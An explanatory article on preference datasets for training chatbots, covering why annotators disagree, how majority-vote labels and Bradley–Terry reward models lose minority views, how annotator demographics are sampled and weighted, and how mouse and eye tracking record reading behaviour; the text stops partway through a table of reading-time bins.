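# Using annotator demographics and behavioural traces to represent differing opinions in preference datasets

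## What a single preference label leaves out

A preference dataset contains prompts, candidate responses and human judgments of which response is better or how good each one is. AI developers use these datasets to train chatbots to give answers that people like. The annotators who supply the judgments often disagree. Developers usually settle each disagreement by majority vote and train only on the winner. Pluralistic modelling is the attempt to represent the spread of judgments instead.

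Two kinds of information about annotators could help with that. Demographics are facts that annotators report about themselves, such as age, gender, country, ethnicity or education. A behavioural trace records how an annotator acted while judging, including how long they took, what they reread, and where their mouse or eyes went. Researchers have mostly studied the two separately.

### From a choice to a reward

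A developer makes each item of a preference dataset by showing an annotator a prompt and two responses and asking which response is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a typical case from MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 such pairs. The prompt asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response explains that physical discipline is not an acceptable way to train an animal, and the other lists some methods of physical discipline.

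Developers use these choices in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect preference data and fit a reward model to it, which gives any response a score meant to predict how much people would prefer it. Finally, the language model writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the language model towards responses that score well. RLHF is now one of several stages in finishing a model, and AI systems supply many of the judgments that only people could once give. According to Lambert, the leading labs still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

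The link between choices and scores is usually the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of pairwise choice. If responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that a judge prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response depends only on the gap between the two responses' scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average loss $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the dataset, which pushes the scores of chosen responses above those of rejected ones.

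Suppose ten annotators judge the pet item. Six choose the response that rejects physical discipline and four choose the list. Majority vote turns this into a single row, with the first response marked "chosen" and the second "rejected". A ten-to-zero vote for the first response would produce the same row. On that row alone, the reward model's loss always falls as the gap between its scores for the chosen and rejected responses widens, so nothing in the data keeps the model's prediction near an even split.

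If all ten votes are kept, the average loss becomes $-0.6 \log \sigma(d) - 0.4 \log \sigma(-d)$, where $d$ is the gap. This loss is smallest when $\sigma(d) = 0.6$, so $d$ is $\ln(6/4)$, or about 0.41. Increasing the gap to 3 would nearly double the loss, because the four dissenting votes are now included.

Even the full count is ambiguous, though. Perhaps all ten people saw little between the responses, and each had a 60% chance of picking the first. Or perhaps six people were firmly for it and four firmly against. The best-fitting gap is 0.41 in both cases. In the first case a chatbot that always gives the majority's answer disappoints nobody much. In the second it fails four people in ten, and the single score contains no trace of them. (Pooled choices can also mislead about what people want on average, a separate problem that belongs with the methods for combining opinions.)

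Many annotation forms ask how much better the preferred response is, but developers often discard this information. Lambert describes early work that used an eight-point scale and still reduced each answer to chosen or rejected before training. The developers of Llama 2 used the size of the difference as a margin in the loss, then dropped the term in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. Some datasets never record disagreement at all. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) notes that each item in the Helpful-Harmless dataset had only one annotator. Other datasets record disagreement but remove some of it, as in the original release of HelpSteer2, which left out the samples on which annotators disagreed most.

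Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual judgments behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. After setting aside pairs on which every annotator reported a tie or only a slight preference, they found that annotators preferred opposite responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The reward models they trained favoured one response about as decisively when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. This held even when the researchers trained on every individual vote, so keeping the votes is not enough if the model still gives each response a single score. On MultiPref pairs that most annotators had called a tie, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to majority labels gave its favoured response a 66% chance of winning on average, compared with 79% on pairs with a clear and uncontested preference.

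### Why annotators disagree

The four annotators who voted for the list of ways to discipline a pet could have had different reasons. One may think mild physical correction is legitimate and want the advice. Another may disapprove of it but have taken "better" to mean "answers the question the user asked". A third may have had no real view and would have chosen differently at another time. The fourth may have clicked without reading to the end. Values, interpretations of the instructions, weak preferences and carelessness all produce the same label in the dataset. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) criticises current methods for recording that one answer is better but not why.

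Values here include taste, which seems to account for much of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues read samples of contested pairs and sorted them by apparent cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Length was the most common, contributing to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32%, respectively. Refusals on safety grounds, as in the pet item, contributed to 16% of the MultiPref cases and none of the HelpSteer2 cases. The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotator error.

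That conclusion rests on the researchers' own reading of the prompts and responses. They could see that two responses differed in length, but not whether the difference decided a given annotator's choice. When they coded the same examples independently, they agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of just under 0.6. Their scheme also has no category for annotators who did not read the examples. The analysis is therefore good evidence that annotators had something to disagree about, but weaker evidence about how many were paying attention.

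Annotators can interpret the same prompt differently. One HelpSteer2 user asked the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a database program. One response described itself as a server, while the other imitated the program's command line, and both are fair interpretations. Annotators can also interpret their instructions differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to a second and actionable to a third. Each can apply their own meaning consistently, so asking them the same question twice would not reveal the difference.

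There is no sharp line between a weak preference and no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one annotator in PRISM, a dataset that links ratings to annotator profiles, had rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. It is hard to say what opinion these ratings could express. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) applies a psychology technique called choice blindness, in which the experimenter secretly swaps a person's recorded choice for the option they rejected. Its annotators did not detect the swaps. Many of their preferences may have been weak, but they could also have missed the swaps through inattention or poor memory.

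Carelessness is harder to count because a careless answer looks the same as an unstable one. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, cites research in which annotators contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time across four language tasks, and evidence that some workers choose labels to maximise their pay. The survey separates systematic variation, which a model could learn to predict, from random variation.

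Each cause of disagreement calls for a different response. If annotators differ in their values, a developer might train a model that can serve both sides. Ghafouri and colleagues advise repairing the instructions if annotators understood them differently, and dropping an answer or giving it less weight if there was no opinion behind it. A developer who confuses carelessness with a minority view will keep noise in the dataset or remove real opinions from it.

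### Who judged, and how they judged

Demographics can help explain why annotators disagree. If the four annotators who chose the list shared a country or a generation, a difference in outlook would be a more plausible explanation than four independent mistakes. Finding no demographic difference would be only weak evidence against a difference in outlook, since people can have different values and still match in every category on the form. Xu and Jurgens report that gender, race, age and political orientation correlate with how people judge toxic or hateful language. A group's average is still a poor guide to any one member's judgment. On less socially charged tasks, such as rating how similar two words are, demographics do not consistently explain the differences. Even for offensiveness, one result in their survey is that moral values matter more than geographic or cultural background.

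Behavioural traces can suggest how firmly an annotator held a view and how carefully they reached it. But when de Langis and colleagues recorded mouse movements while people judged pairs of responses, they listed at least two plausible meanings for most of their measures. Going back and forth between the responses can indicate indecision or caution. If the mouse covers only a small part of the text, the annotator may have been careless, or one response may have been so plainly worse that there was no need to read on.

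Recording both annotator demographics and behavioural traces is useful because each supplies information the other lacks. Without a behavioural trace, a hurried click by a sixty-year-old woman is treated as an opinion from her demographic group. A slow, attentive minority vote looks like a considered judgment, but without demographics nobody can tell whose outlook it might represent or whether the dataset includes enough people like that voter.

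De Langis and colleagues suggest in one sentence of the discussion section of their November 2025 paper that using reading patterns together with demographic data "may enhance pluralistic opinion modeling". They offer this as an idea for others to pursue. They had asked their participants for race, gender and age, but they analyse how reading behaviour relates to agreement between annotators without using those answers.

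### Three things a pluralistic model might do

What counts as enhancement depends on what the model is for. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defined three aims that later work has largely adopted. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) restates them using one example, whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

A model with the first aim, Overton pluralism, covers the defensible views on a question. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Asked about car-free streets, such a model would set out the arguments for expanding them broadly, expanding them with exemptions, and keeping access as it is. It would include a defensible view even if few people held it.

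Under steerable pluralism, the model follows a stated perspective. If it is told to put access for people with limited mobility first, it should reason from that priority and reach the conclusions that priority supports. Changing its answer when the instruction changes is not enough, because the change might come from a stereotype.

Distributional pluralism means matching the shares of opinion in a population. In an invented example where half the residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, the model should give those answers in those proportions. Mentioning all three positions every time would satisfy the first aim without using the percentages, whereas a model that matches the percentages will omit the 20% position from four in five short answers. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that proportional matching repeats a harmful opinion in proportion to how many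 people hold it.

Steerable and distributional pluralism also require someone to decide whose opinions count. Wu and Bodhwani argue that this applies to the first aim as well, and that choosing a whole population, a country or a subgroup sets the target as much as the aim does. These choices determine what the dataset needs. Matching a population's shares of opinion requires a sample that resembles it, so demographics are close to indispensable. Covering the defensible views requires finding the rare ones and deciding whether a lone dissenting vote reflects a view at all. For that decision, a record of how the person judged could be more useful than their age.

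### What makes a preference reasonable

A useful working criterion for that decision is "reasonable preference", meaning a judgment that someone who read the material and understood the task could hold on reflection. A reasonable preference can be slight or held by a minority, and it need not be correct. A choice is excluded if it makes sense only when the annotator skipped the text or misunderstood the question.

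The idea has a background in political philosophy. Public reason is the view that political principles should be justifiable to the people they govern. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, nearly all defenders of this view assume that deep disagreements arise even when human reasoning works normally under fairly good conditions, and not merely from prejudice, self-interest or irrationality. John Rawls gave the most influential account of why. If he was right, careful annotators with clear instructions will still disagree, and we should be suspicious of a dataset in which they never do.

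The term "reasonable" is still contestable, first because someone has to apply it. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths" of the population would agree with it. They concede that the boundary is hard to draw and that drawing it badly leads to false balance. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) asks for whom an answer is supposed to be reasonable, and notes that a clinician, a hospital administrator and a patient advocate have different ideas of what counts as a relevant concern. Wu and Bodhwani similarly argue that, in evaluation, the set of defensible views depends on who proposed them and who judged them.

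The phrase "on reflection" is no more definite. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats what a person endorses on reflection as dependent on when they are asked, since people come to regret some things they wanted and to approve of others they resisted. In a small example from Ghafouri and colleagues, a PRISM annotator rated a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The answer could pass for balanced or evasive. A thoughtful person could defend either score, so both ratings meet the definition, and it offers no way to choose between them.

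When both responses are decent, an attentive reader could almost always choose either one, so a random click will often match a reasonable preference. The label can therefore show at most that a reasonable person could hold that preference. Evidence about how the annotator judged the responses bears more directly on whether they actually held it than the choice does.

Some critics doubt that better preference data would be enough. Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) that where people reasonably disagree about morals, none of crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI (which trains a model against written principles) gives a controversial output sufficient justification or political legitimacy. Even a dataset that recorded every annotator's background and every hesitation would not settle what a chatbot should say about a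 contested question such as how to discipline a pet.

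## Choosing whose opinions to collect and recording who the annotators are

Before recruiting annotators, the people building a preference dataset have to decide which population it should represent, such as a chatbot's current users, the adults of one country, or everyone the chatbot's answers affect. In *Who is the public?*, a report on a workshop about public feedback on AI, Jessica Dai (2026) considers three possible publics: users, people who take part in studies or polls, and anyone who wants to report an experience. Their views can differ widely. One workshop speaker showed polls in which AI experts and users of the chatbot Claude were generally positive about AI, while a demographically representative sample of Americans was generally negative.

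In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) simulated what happens when a narrow group chooses a language model for everyone. For their dataset, PRISM, 1,500 people filled in a survey, and 1,396 of them then talked with 21 language models and rated the replies. The researchers drew groups of up to 100 people from the US participants, picked each group's favourite model, and measured how well it suited others. The models picked by all-male groups suited the US sample as a whole less well than those picked by mixed groups. The models picked by all-white groups suited the whole sample better on average than those picked by representative groups, but suited non-white participants worse. The most popular model was people's first choice only 45% of the time when they saw it beside three others. The researchers chose among existing models, so the simulation cannot show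 how a model trained on each group's feedback would behave.

### From group opinions to a population's opinion

A population's opinion is a weighted sum of the opinions of its groups. Wu and Bodhwani write this as

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_g w_g \, P(y \mid x, g)$$

where $x$ is a question, $y$ an answer, and $w_g$ the share of the population in group $g$. Suppose that 60% of a country's adults are under 50 and 40% are older, and that 70% of the younger group and 30% of the older group prefer response A. Support for A across the country is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 54%.

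A population-weighted sum of group opinions is valid only if everyone belongs to exactly one group. If 40% of people are over 50 and women make up half of each age group, weighting women's opinion by 0.5 and the older group's by 0.4 counts older women twice and omits younger men, who are 30% of the country. Researchers can avoid this by dividing the population into four cells (younger women, older women, younger men, older men) and summing over those. They also need each cell's true share, from a census or similar source, so an attribute without reliable population figures is of little use for weighting.

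### Whom to invite

A sampling frame is the set of people researchers can invite. The most common one in this field is a crowdwork platform, where registered workers choose paid online tasks. Researchers can set quotas, which close the study to a group once enough of its members have taken part, or ask the platform for a sample that matches a census. Survey companies have their own panels.

Kirk and colleagues recruited PRISM's participants through the platform Prolific in late 2023 and paid them £9 an hour. Prolific offered census-matched samples only for the UK and the US, matched only on age, ethnicity and gender, with a minimum of 300 people. Outside those two countries, Prolific's workers are concentrated in Europe and North America, so the researchers opened 33 separate country studies and gave each region a similar number of places. The participants were born in 75 countries, but they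 still skew white, Western and educated, and all of them speak English.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, sampled from different populations for a survey and a preference dataset. For the survey, the polling company YouGov supplied a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For the dataset, called Community Alignment, the researchers hired 3,603 annotators in the same five countries through a data-labelling vendor. They asked the vendor to match the annotators to each country's generative AI users on age, gender and education, and fell back on national figures for ethnicity.

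The vendor could usually invite the right mix of people, but a different mix completed the work. In India, 69% of the annotators were men. Annotators over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by live video call. After a second wave of recruitment aimed at the missing groups, the researchers selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. In France, people aged 55 or over are 8% of all annotators and 17% of the balanced subset, about 39 people in both cases. Their share rose because the selection left out younger annotators, so the older group's opinions still come from the same few dozen people.

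A sample that mirrors a country's population is the wrong design for some purposes. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) built the *DICES Dataset* to compare how different groups judge the safety of chatbot conversations. For one part, DICES-350, they sought equal numbers of US raters in twelve groups, crossing three age bands with four racial or ethnic categories. Equal groups make the comparisons more precise, but anyone who wants a national figure from the same data has to weight each group by its real share of the population.

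### How many people judge each item

Most annotation tasks use three to five raters per conversation, according to Aroyo and colleagues. That is too few to find minority opinions reliably. If one person in ten holds a view, five randomly chosen raters have a 59% chance of including nobody who holds it. With ten raters the chance is 35%, and with seventy it is below 0.1%.

DICES has 60 to 70 ratings for each of 990 conversations and 123 ratings for each of another 350. Collecting more ratings per conversation means covering fewer conversations with the same number of ratings. With five raters each, the 43,050 sets of ratings for the 350 conversations could have covered 8,610 conversations. The researchers leave open how many raters would be ideal.

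In PRISM, by contrast, participants wrote their own prompts, so a typical exchange has a single judge. This captures what people want to talk about, but two people's ratings may differ because they asked about different things. Some prompts overlapped by chance, including fourteen near-identical ones about whether God exists, half of them from religious participants. People's scores still differed on shared prompts like these. Community Alignment combines the two approaches. At least ten annotators judged each of 2,582 preset prompts, and annotators also supplied their own.

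Even a well-chosen panel can express only the preferences that the available responses allow. A dataset could include many religious annotators, for example, and still not record what they would have preferred to read. Zhang, Milli and colleagues checked sets of four responses that language models had generated independently. On average, only 15% of the sets contained a response in line with traditional values, although their survey had found many people in every country who preferred such responses. When the researchers instead asked a model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. They used this second method for Community Alignment.

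### What to ask annotators, and how to link their answers

Aroyo and colleagues limited their demographic categories to country, gender, race or ethnicity, and age band. They explain that fewer categories made recruitment quicker and the analysis simpler, and kept enough people in each group for statistical comparisons. PRISM's much longer survey covers age, gender, education, employment, marital status, ethnicity, religion, English proficiency, and countries of birth and residence. Every question has a "prefer not to say" option.

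PRISM also has attitude questions. Participants described their values in their own words, wrote instructions for an ideal chatbot, and rated the importance of qualities such as factuality and creativity. Such answers are attractive because, as noted earlier, moral values can matter more than geography in judgments of offensiveness. They are no substitute for judgments of actual responses, however. What participants called important in the survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing one response over another. (How well any background question predicts a judgment is a matter for the predictive models.)

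A stable identifier is a code that links all of one annotator's answers without naming the person. Researchers can use it to assemble a rating history and to see whether two conflicting labels came from two people or from one inconsistent person. They can also count how many people labelled a dataset. Zhang, Milli and colleagues note that the Helpful-Harmless dataset has about 170,000 comparisons from 115 annotators, and that 28 of them supplied most of the comparisons. Linking a person's answers also makes it easier to re-identify them, which is a problem when storing or releasing the data.

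| Dataset | Described by | Annotators | Countries | Judgments per item | Background recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Kirk and colleagues | 1,500 surveyed, 1,396 in conversations | 75 of birth, 38 of residence | Usually one | Ten demographic questions, values, stated preferences, AI use |
| DICES-990 | Aroyo and colleagues | 173 | US, India | 60–70 | Country, gender, race or ethnicity, age band |
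| DICES-350 | Aroyo and colleagues | 123, with 104 kept | US | 123, with 104 kept | Gender, race or ethnicity, age band |
| Community Alignment | Zhang, Milli and colleagues | 3,603 | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | Age, gender, ethnicity, education, political orientation |

DICES-350 also includes a simple behavioural trace, the time each rater spent on each conversation. The researchers used it, along with signs such as giving every conversation the same label, to identify 19 raters and discard their work. Based on the counts before and after, they removed 14 of the 61 men and 5 of the 62 women. The men may have been less careful, or some of them may have worked faster. Either way, filtering raters by behaviour can undo a demographic balance, so it makes sense to check the balance again after cleaning.

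People who later use a dataset need to know what its creators asked and whom they asked. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) includes a field for annotator demographics and uses DICES to illustrate it. A demographic summary helps someone choose a dataset, but reweighting the dataset requires each annotator's demographics.

### Using survey answers in place of annotators

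National values surveys already have better samples than most annotation projects can afford. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) turns one of them, the Integrated Values Survey, into preference data. The survey contains answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries, largely from face-to-face interviews with nationally representative samples. The first release of PLURAL, in July 2026, uses 100 respondents from each of 20 countries.

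The researchers kept 41 groups of questions about how people ought to live, such as what qualities children should learn. For each respondent and question group, they gave a language model the person's demographic profile, the questions and the answers. The model generated realistic requests for advice, each with one response that fits the survey answers and one that contradicts them. A second step expanded the responses to the length of normal chatbot replies. This produced about 500,000 synthetic examples.

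The synthetic data keeps much of the information in the survey answers. A simple classifier identified which of five countries a respondent came from 89% of the time using the survey answers and 78% using the synthetic data, compared with 20% by guessing. The researchers also trained a separate model for each country and compared it with that country's profile in an independent study of cultural values. Training reduced the error by 16% (Japan) to 28% (India). In a test on India, data from invented personas reduced the error by 7% and the survey-based data by 18%, which suggests that the real answers added something beyond what the language model would generate about Indians without them.

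The weakness of PLURAL is that its respondents never saw the responses it records them as preferring. A language model inferred those preferences, and because it knew each person's age, sex and country, it could have filled gaps with stereotypes. The researchers checked examples by hand and found no sign that people with similar profiles were repeatedly getting the same scenario. But nobody performed the task, so there is no behavioural trace to examine, and no item has a second judge.

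It is also unclear how far survey values apply to ordinary chatbot use. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel plans, and found that two major dimensions of cultural values explained little of the difference between countries. People within each country varied widely on both dimensions. Knowing how Japan and Brazil differ on child-rearing, for example, may not help predict which packing list a Brazilian would prefer. Training also reduced variation, and the models for different countries kept only about 18% of the spread between the countries' real profiles. PLURAL looks most useful for value-laden questions in countries where recruiting annotators is hard, and as a supplement to direct judgments elsewhere.

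### Weighting and small groups

Suppose a platform supplies 100 annotators for the country described above, where 60% of adults are under 50 and true support for response A is 54%. Eighty of the annotators are under 50 and 20 are older. If each group answers as that age group would in the population, 56 younger and 6 older annotators choose A, so raw support for A is 62%.

Weighting corrects this by dividing each group's population share by its sample share. Younger annotators get a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and older ones 0.4/0.2 = 2.0. Weighted support is then (56 × 0.75 + 6 × 2.0)/100, which is 54%. The correction costs precision. A standard approximation for the effective sample size is

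$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{100^2}{80 \times 0.75^2 + 20 \times 2^2} = \frac{10{,}000}{125} = 80$$

The weighted result is about as precise as one from a simple random sample of 80 people. For an opinion held by about half of people, the 95% margin of error grows from about 10 to 11 percentage points.

That is a modest loss, but weights also magnify the effect of mistakes. Two older annotators who click at random account for 4% of the weighted total, compared with 1.5% for two younger ones. Evidence about how carefully people judged is therefore most useful for the groups that are hardest to recruit.

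Crossing several attributes causes a more serious problem because it leaves fewer people in each cell. PLURAL's sampling plan crosses two sexes, four age bands and three levels of education, which makes 24 cells. The table below shows the margin of error for one cell's opinion, again near 50%, when 100 people are divided evenly among the cells at each stage.

| Attributes crossed | Cells | People per cell | 95% margin of error |
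|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100 | ±10 points |
| Sex | 2 | 50 | ±14 points |
| Sex and age | 8 | 12.5 | ±28 points |
| Sex, age and education | 24 | About 4 | ±48 points |

With only four people in a cell, the data are compatible with almost any level of support. Real populations are not spread evenly across cells, so some cells will have nobody in the sample. If a cell contains 1% of the population, a random sample of 100 people has a 37% chance of missing it. Weighting cannot fix an empty cell because there are no answers to weight. To expect 100 people from a 1% cell, researchers would have to recruit 10,000 people at random or specifically seek out members of that cell.

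This is consistent with PLURAL's claim to be representative, because simulations by Agarwal and colleagues showed that 100 people per country are enough to closely reproduce the proportions of the 24 cells. But so few people fall in each cell that its opinion remains almost unknown, so the sample supports statements about Japan but not about older Japanese women with little schooling.

Collecting more judgments from the same people does not solve the problem either. In the DICES-350 design, each of the twelve groups was to have ten members, who would each rate all 350 conversations. That gives plenty of information about those ten people, but they are still a small sample of their group. Researchers can merge cells, recruit extra members of small groups, or fit a multilevel model. The model makes a small cell's estimate more stable by pulling it towards the value predicted from the larger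 groups, which assumes that the cell is less unusual than its few members suggest.

### What a matched sample leaves out

Matching on age, gender and ethnicity does not make annotators typical of their groups. Half of Community Alignment's French annotators had done at least some graduate study, as had 48% of those in the balanced subset. Zhang, Milli and colleagues note that crowdworkers tend to be well educated and that everyone on the project needed some English to read the instructions. They had planned to balance education too but gave up, and they warn against treating the subset as fully representative.

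Age has a similar problem. An annotator over 55 who manages to use an unfamiliar online tool, with or without a video call, may differ in several ways from a neighbour of the same age who would never have signed up. Giving the annotator's responses more weight doesn't add the neighbour's opinions to the dataset.

Pay also affects who takes part. Dai notes that academic studies on Prolific typically pay up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 US states, and that people at the workshop did not know how to reason about the effect. Community Alignment paid between $28 and $90 an hour and still attracted an unusually educated group, so higher pay does not fully solve the problem. It is uncertain how much any of this changes which responses people prefer. Researchers could test this directly by giving the same items to platform workers and a random sample of the public, then comparing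 people with the same demographics across the two groups.

The meaning of demographic categories also varies by country. Community Alignment records ethnicity in the US with categories such as white, Black and Asian. Official figures on ethnicity are scarce or absent in France, Italy and India, so it uses other distinctions there: immigrants and non-immigrants in France, Italians and foreign nationals in Italy, and mainly Indo-Aryan and Dravidian in India. "Balanced on ethnicity" therefore means something different in each country, and pooling the categories from all five countries into one variable would make little sense.

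PRISM participants described their ethnicity and religion in their own words, and the researchers grouped the answers afterwards. This respects how people see themselves, but broad groups can still mislead. *The PRISM Alignment Project* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that 94% of the participants in the "Middle East" group were from Israel and 57% were Jewish. This group talked about the Israel-Palestine conflict more than others did, but the researchers could not tell whether nationality, religion or ethnicity was responsible. Keeping the original answers with the groups at least lets others regroup them.

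### Deciding whose feedback to buy next

Most projects fix their recruitment targets at the start. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) instead proposes a method that picks the next judgment to pay for according to who is currently least well represented. The paper considers a developer who can afford human answers for only some comparisons and uses an AI system to predict the rest from each person's profile. These predictions will be better for some people than for others.

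The method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), gives each person $i$ a utility $U_i$, which is 1 minus the average squared error in the labels that stand for that person's preferences. If the AI system puts the chance of choosing A at 0.8 and the person chooses B, the squared error is 0.64. A comparison that the person has actually answered has an error of zero. The developer then tries to maximise

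$$J = \sum_i w_i \, \frac{(U_i + \varepsilon)^{\rho}}{\rho}$$

where $w_i$ is the priority given to person $i$, $\varepsilon$ is a small constant (0.5 in the experiments), and $\rho$ controls how much extra the worst-represented people count. With $\rho = 1$, an improvement is worth the same whoever receives it. With $\rho = -5$, a small improvement for someone whose utility is 0.75 is worth about twice as much as the same improvement for someone at 0.90.

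The true errors are unknown until people answer, so WAPA estimates them by comparing the AI system's predictions with those of three other models. It repeatedly picks the comparison with the largest estimated gain in $J$. The researchers prove that this procedure maximises the estimated objective for a given budget.

The researchers tested WAPA on collections of fictional people with synthetic preferences, and on survey answers from four regions. On the collection for Africa, average utility was 82% with no human answers. Collecting answers to a random 20% of comparisons raised it to 86%, and letting WAPA choose the 20% raised it to 90%. When the researchers doubled the weight of a designated tenth of the people and kept $\rho$ at 1, that tenth received over a third of the budget. The worst-represented people then got less accurate labels than under equal weights. Lowering $\rho$ to −5 reversed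 much of that loss.

These results show that a developer can control who benefits from a limited budget and can write down the priorities so that others can dispute them. They are weaker evidence about recruiting real annotators. The "human" answers were labels already in the datasets, the designated tenth was a random selection rather than a demographic group, and everyone was available to answer at any time. WAPA works within a fixed list of people, so it cannot find people missing from the original sampling frame. It also treats every purchased answer as correct, even though real annotators often contradict themselves and some click without reading.

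## Recording how annotators read and decide

An annotation website can record a lot about what someone did before choosing a response. The simplest behavioural trace is the time between a pair of responses appearing and the annotator clicking on one. It is easy to collect, but two minutes could have been spent reading or away from the desk. Dividing the time by the number of words makes long and short items comparable but doesn't show whether the annotator was reading. A quick answer can also come from a strong preference, which is the idea behind statistical models of response time.

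Researchers can't tell what order someone read in, what they reread or what they skipped without knowing where the person was looking.

### Following a reader's attention

When people read, their eyes pause on a word for a fraction of a second and then jump. Researchers call the pauses fixations. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, measured fixations with a laboratory eye tracker that took 60 readings a second while 24 people evaluated chatbot responses. Each participant had to come to the lab and repeat a calibration until the error was as small as possible. The recorded gaze could still drift onto the line above or below, so the researchers wrote a correction for the drift. They also replaced two participants whose recordings were too inaccurate.

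Webcams are a cheaper way to record gaze. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) used them to estimate where workers on the crowdwork platform Amazon Mechanical Turk were looking while they asked chatbots about topics they had picked. Of the 83 workers, 59 remained after quality checks. De Langis and colleagues decided against webcams for their study because webcams are too imprecise for the small eye movements of reading.

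Chang's team also logged mouse movements, which requires no camera or calibration. However, a cursor can sit still while the eyes move, and cursor and gaze positions were only weakly correlated for short responses. The correlation was strong for longer responses because people had to move the cursor into the text box to scroll.

*Mouse Tracking for Reading (MoTR)* (Wilcox, Ding and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to make the cursor follow the reader's gaze more closely. All the text is blurry except a small spot around the tip of the cursor, so people have to move the mouse along the words to read them. They can skip words and go back, as they would with normal text.

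*Modeling Bottom-up Information Quality during Language Processing* (2025) cites strong correlations between reading times from MoTR and those from eye tracking. For images, however, *Saliency Revisited* (2017) found that the mouse movements of 90 people predicted viewers' gaze less accurately than the gaze of 15 other people did. The results for text are more relevant here, but earlier MoTR studies typically used passages of one or two sentences, and a chatbot's answer is usually much longer.

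| Method | What it records | Main cost | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page timer | Total time, time per word | Almost none | Whether the person was reading |
| Ordinary mouse log | Cursor position, scrolling | Little beyond storage | Where the eyes were when the cursor was still |
| Blurred text and mouse | Time on each word, order, re-reading, skipped text | Slower reading and a special interface | Whether a pause means interest, difficulty or distraction |
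| Webcam | Approximate gaze position | Calibration and lost data | Which word the person was looking at |
| Laboratory eye tracker | Fixations on individual words | Equipment and visits to a lab | Why the person looked there |

Any of these records could help identify someone, so researchers also have to ask for consent and protect the data.

### From mouse events to reading paths

De Langis and colleagues used the blurred-text method to build PreferRead, a dataset of 1,000 response pairs with a record of how three people read each one. They drew the pairs at random from the "helpful" part of the Helpful-Harmless dataset, leaving out the longest tenth and some trivially short ones. The average item has 84 words of prompt and 272 words of responses. The researchers recruited 300 people on Prolific and paid each of them $3 to complete a tutorial and judge ten pairs, for a total of $900 for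 3,000 judgments before any platform fees.

The website logs when the cursor enters and leaves each character. The researchers combine these records into visits to whole words, each with a duration. They discard visits shorter than 160 milliseconds, when the cursor was probably only passing over, and visits longer than 4,000 milliseconds, when the person had probably stopped reading. A word's total reading time is the sum of its remaining visits. For example, if a cursor crosses a word in 90 milliseconds, returns for 350 and later returns for 200, the first visit is discarded and the total is 550 milliseconds.

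The upper limit also discards some real reading. Someone who stops on a word for five seconds to think about it leaves the same record as someone who looked out of the window, so the limit removes both visits.

The next step converts each total into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it is above or below the average:

$$z = \frac{t - \bar{t}}{s}$$

Here $t$ is the time spent on a word, and $\bar{t}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the person's word times on that item. The researchers then sort the scores into bins.

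| Bin | z-score | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No recorded reading |
| 1 | Below −1 | Very short |
| 2 | −1 to −0.5 | Short |
| 3 | −0.5 to 0.5 | Typical |
| 4 | 0.5 to 1 | Long |
| 5 | 1 or above | Very long |

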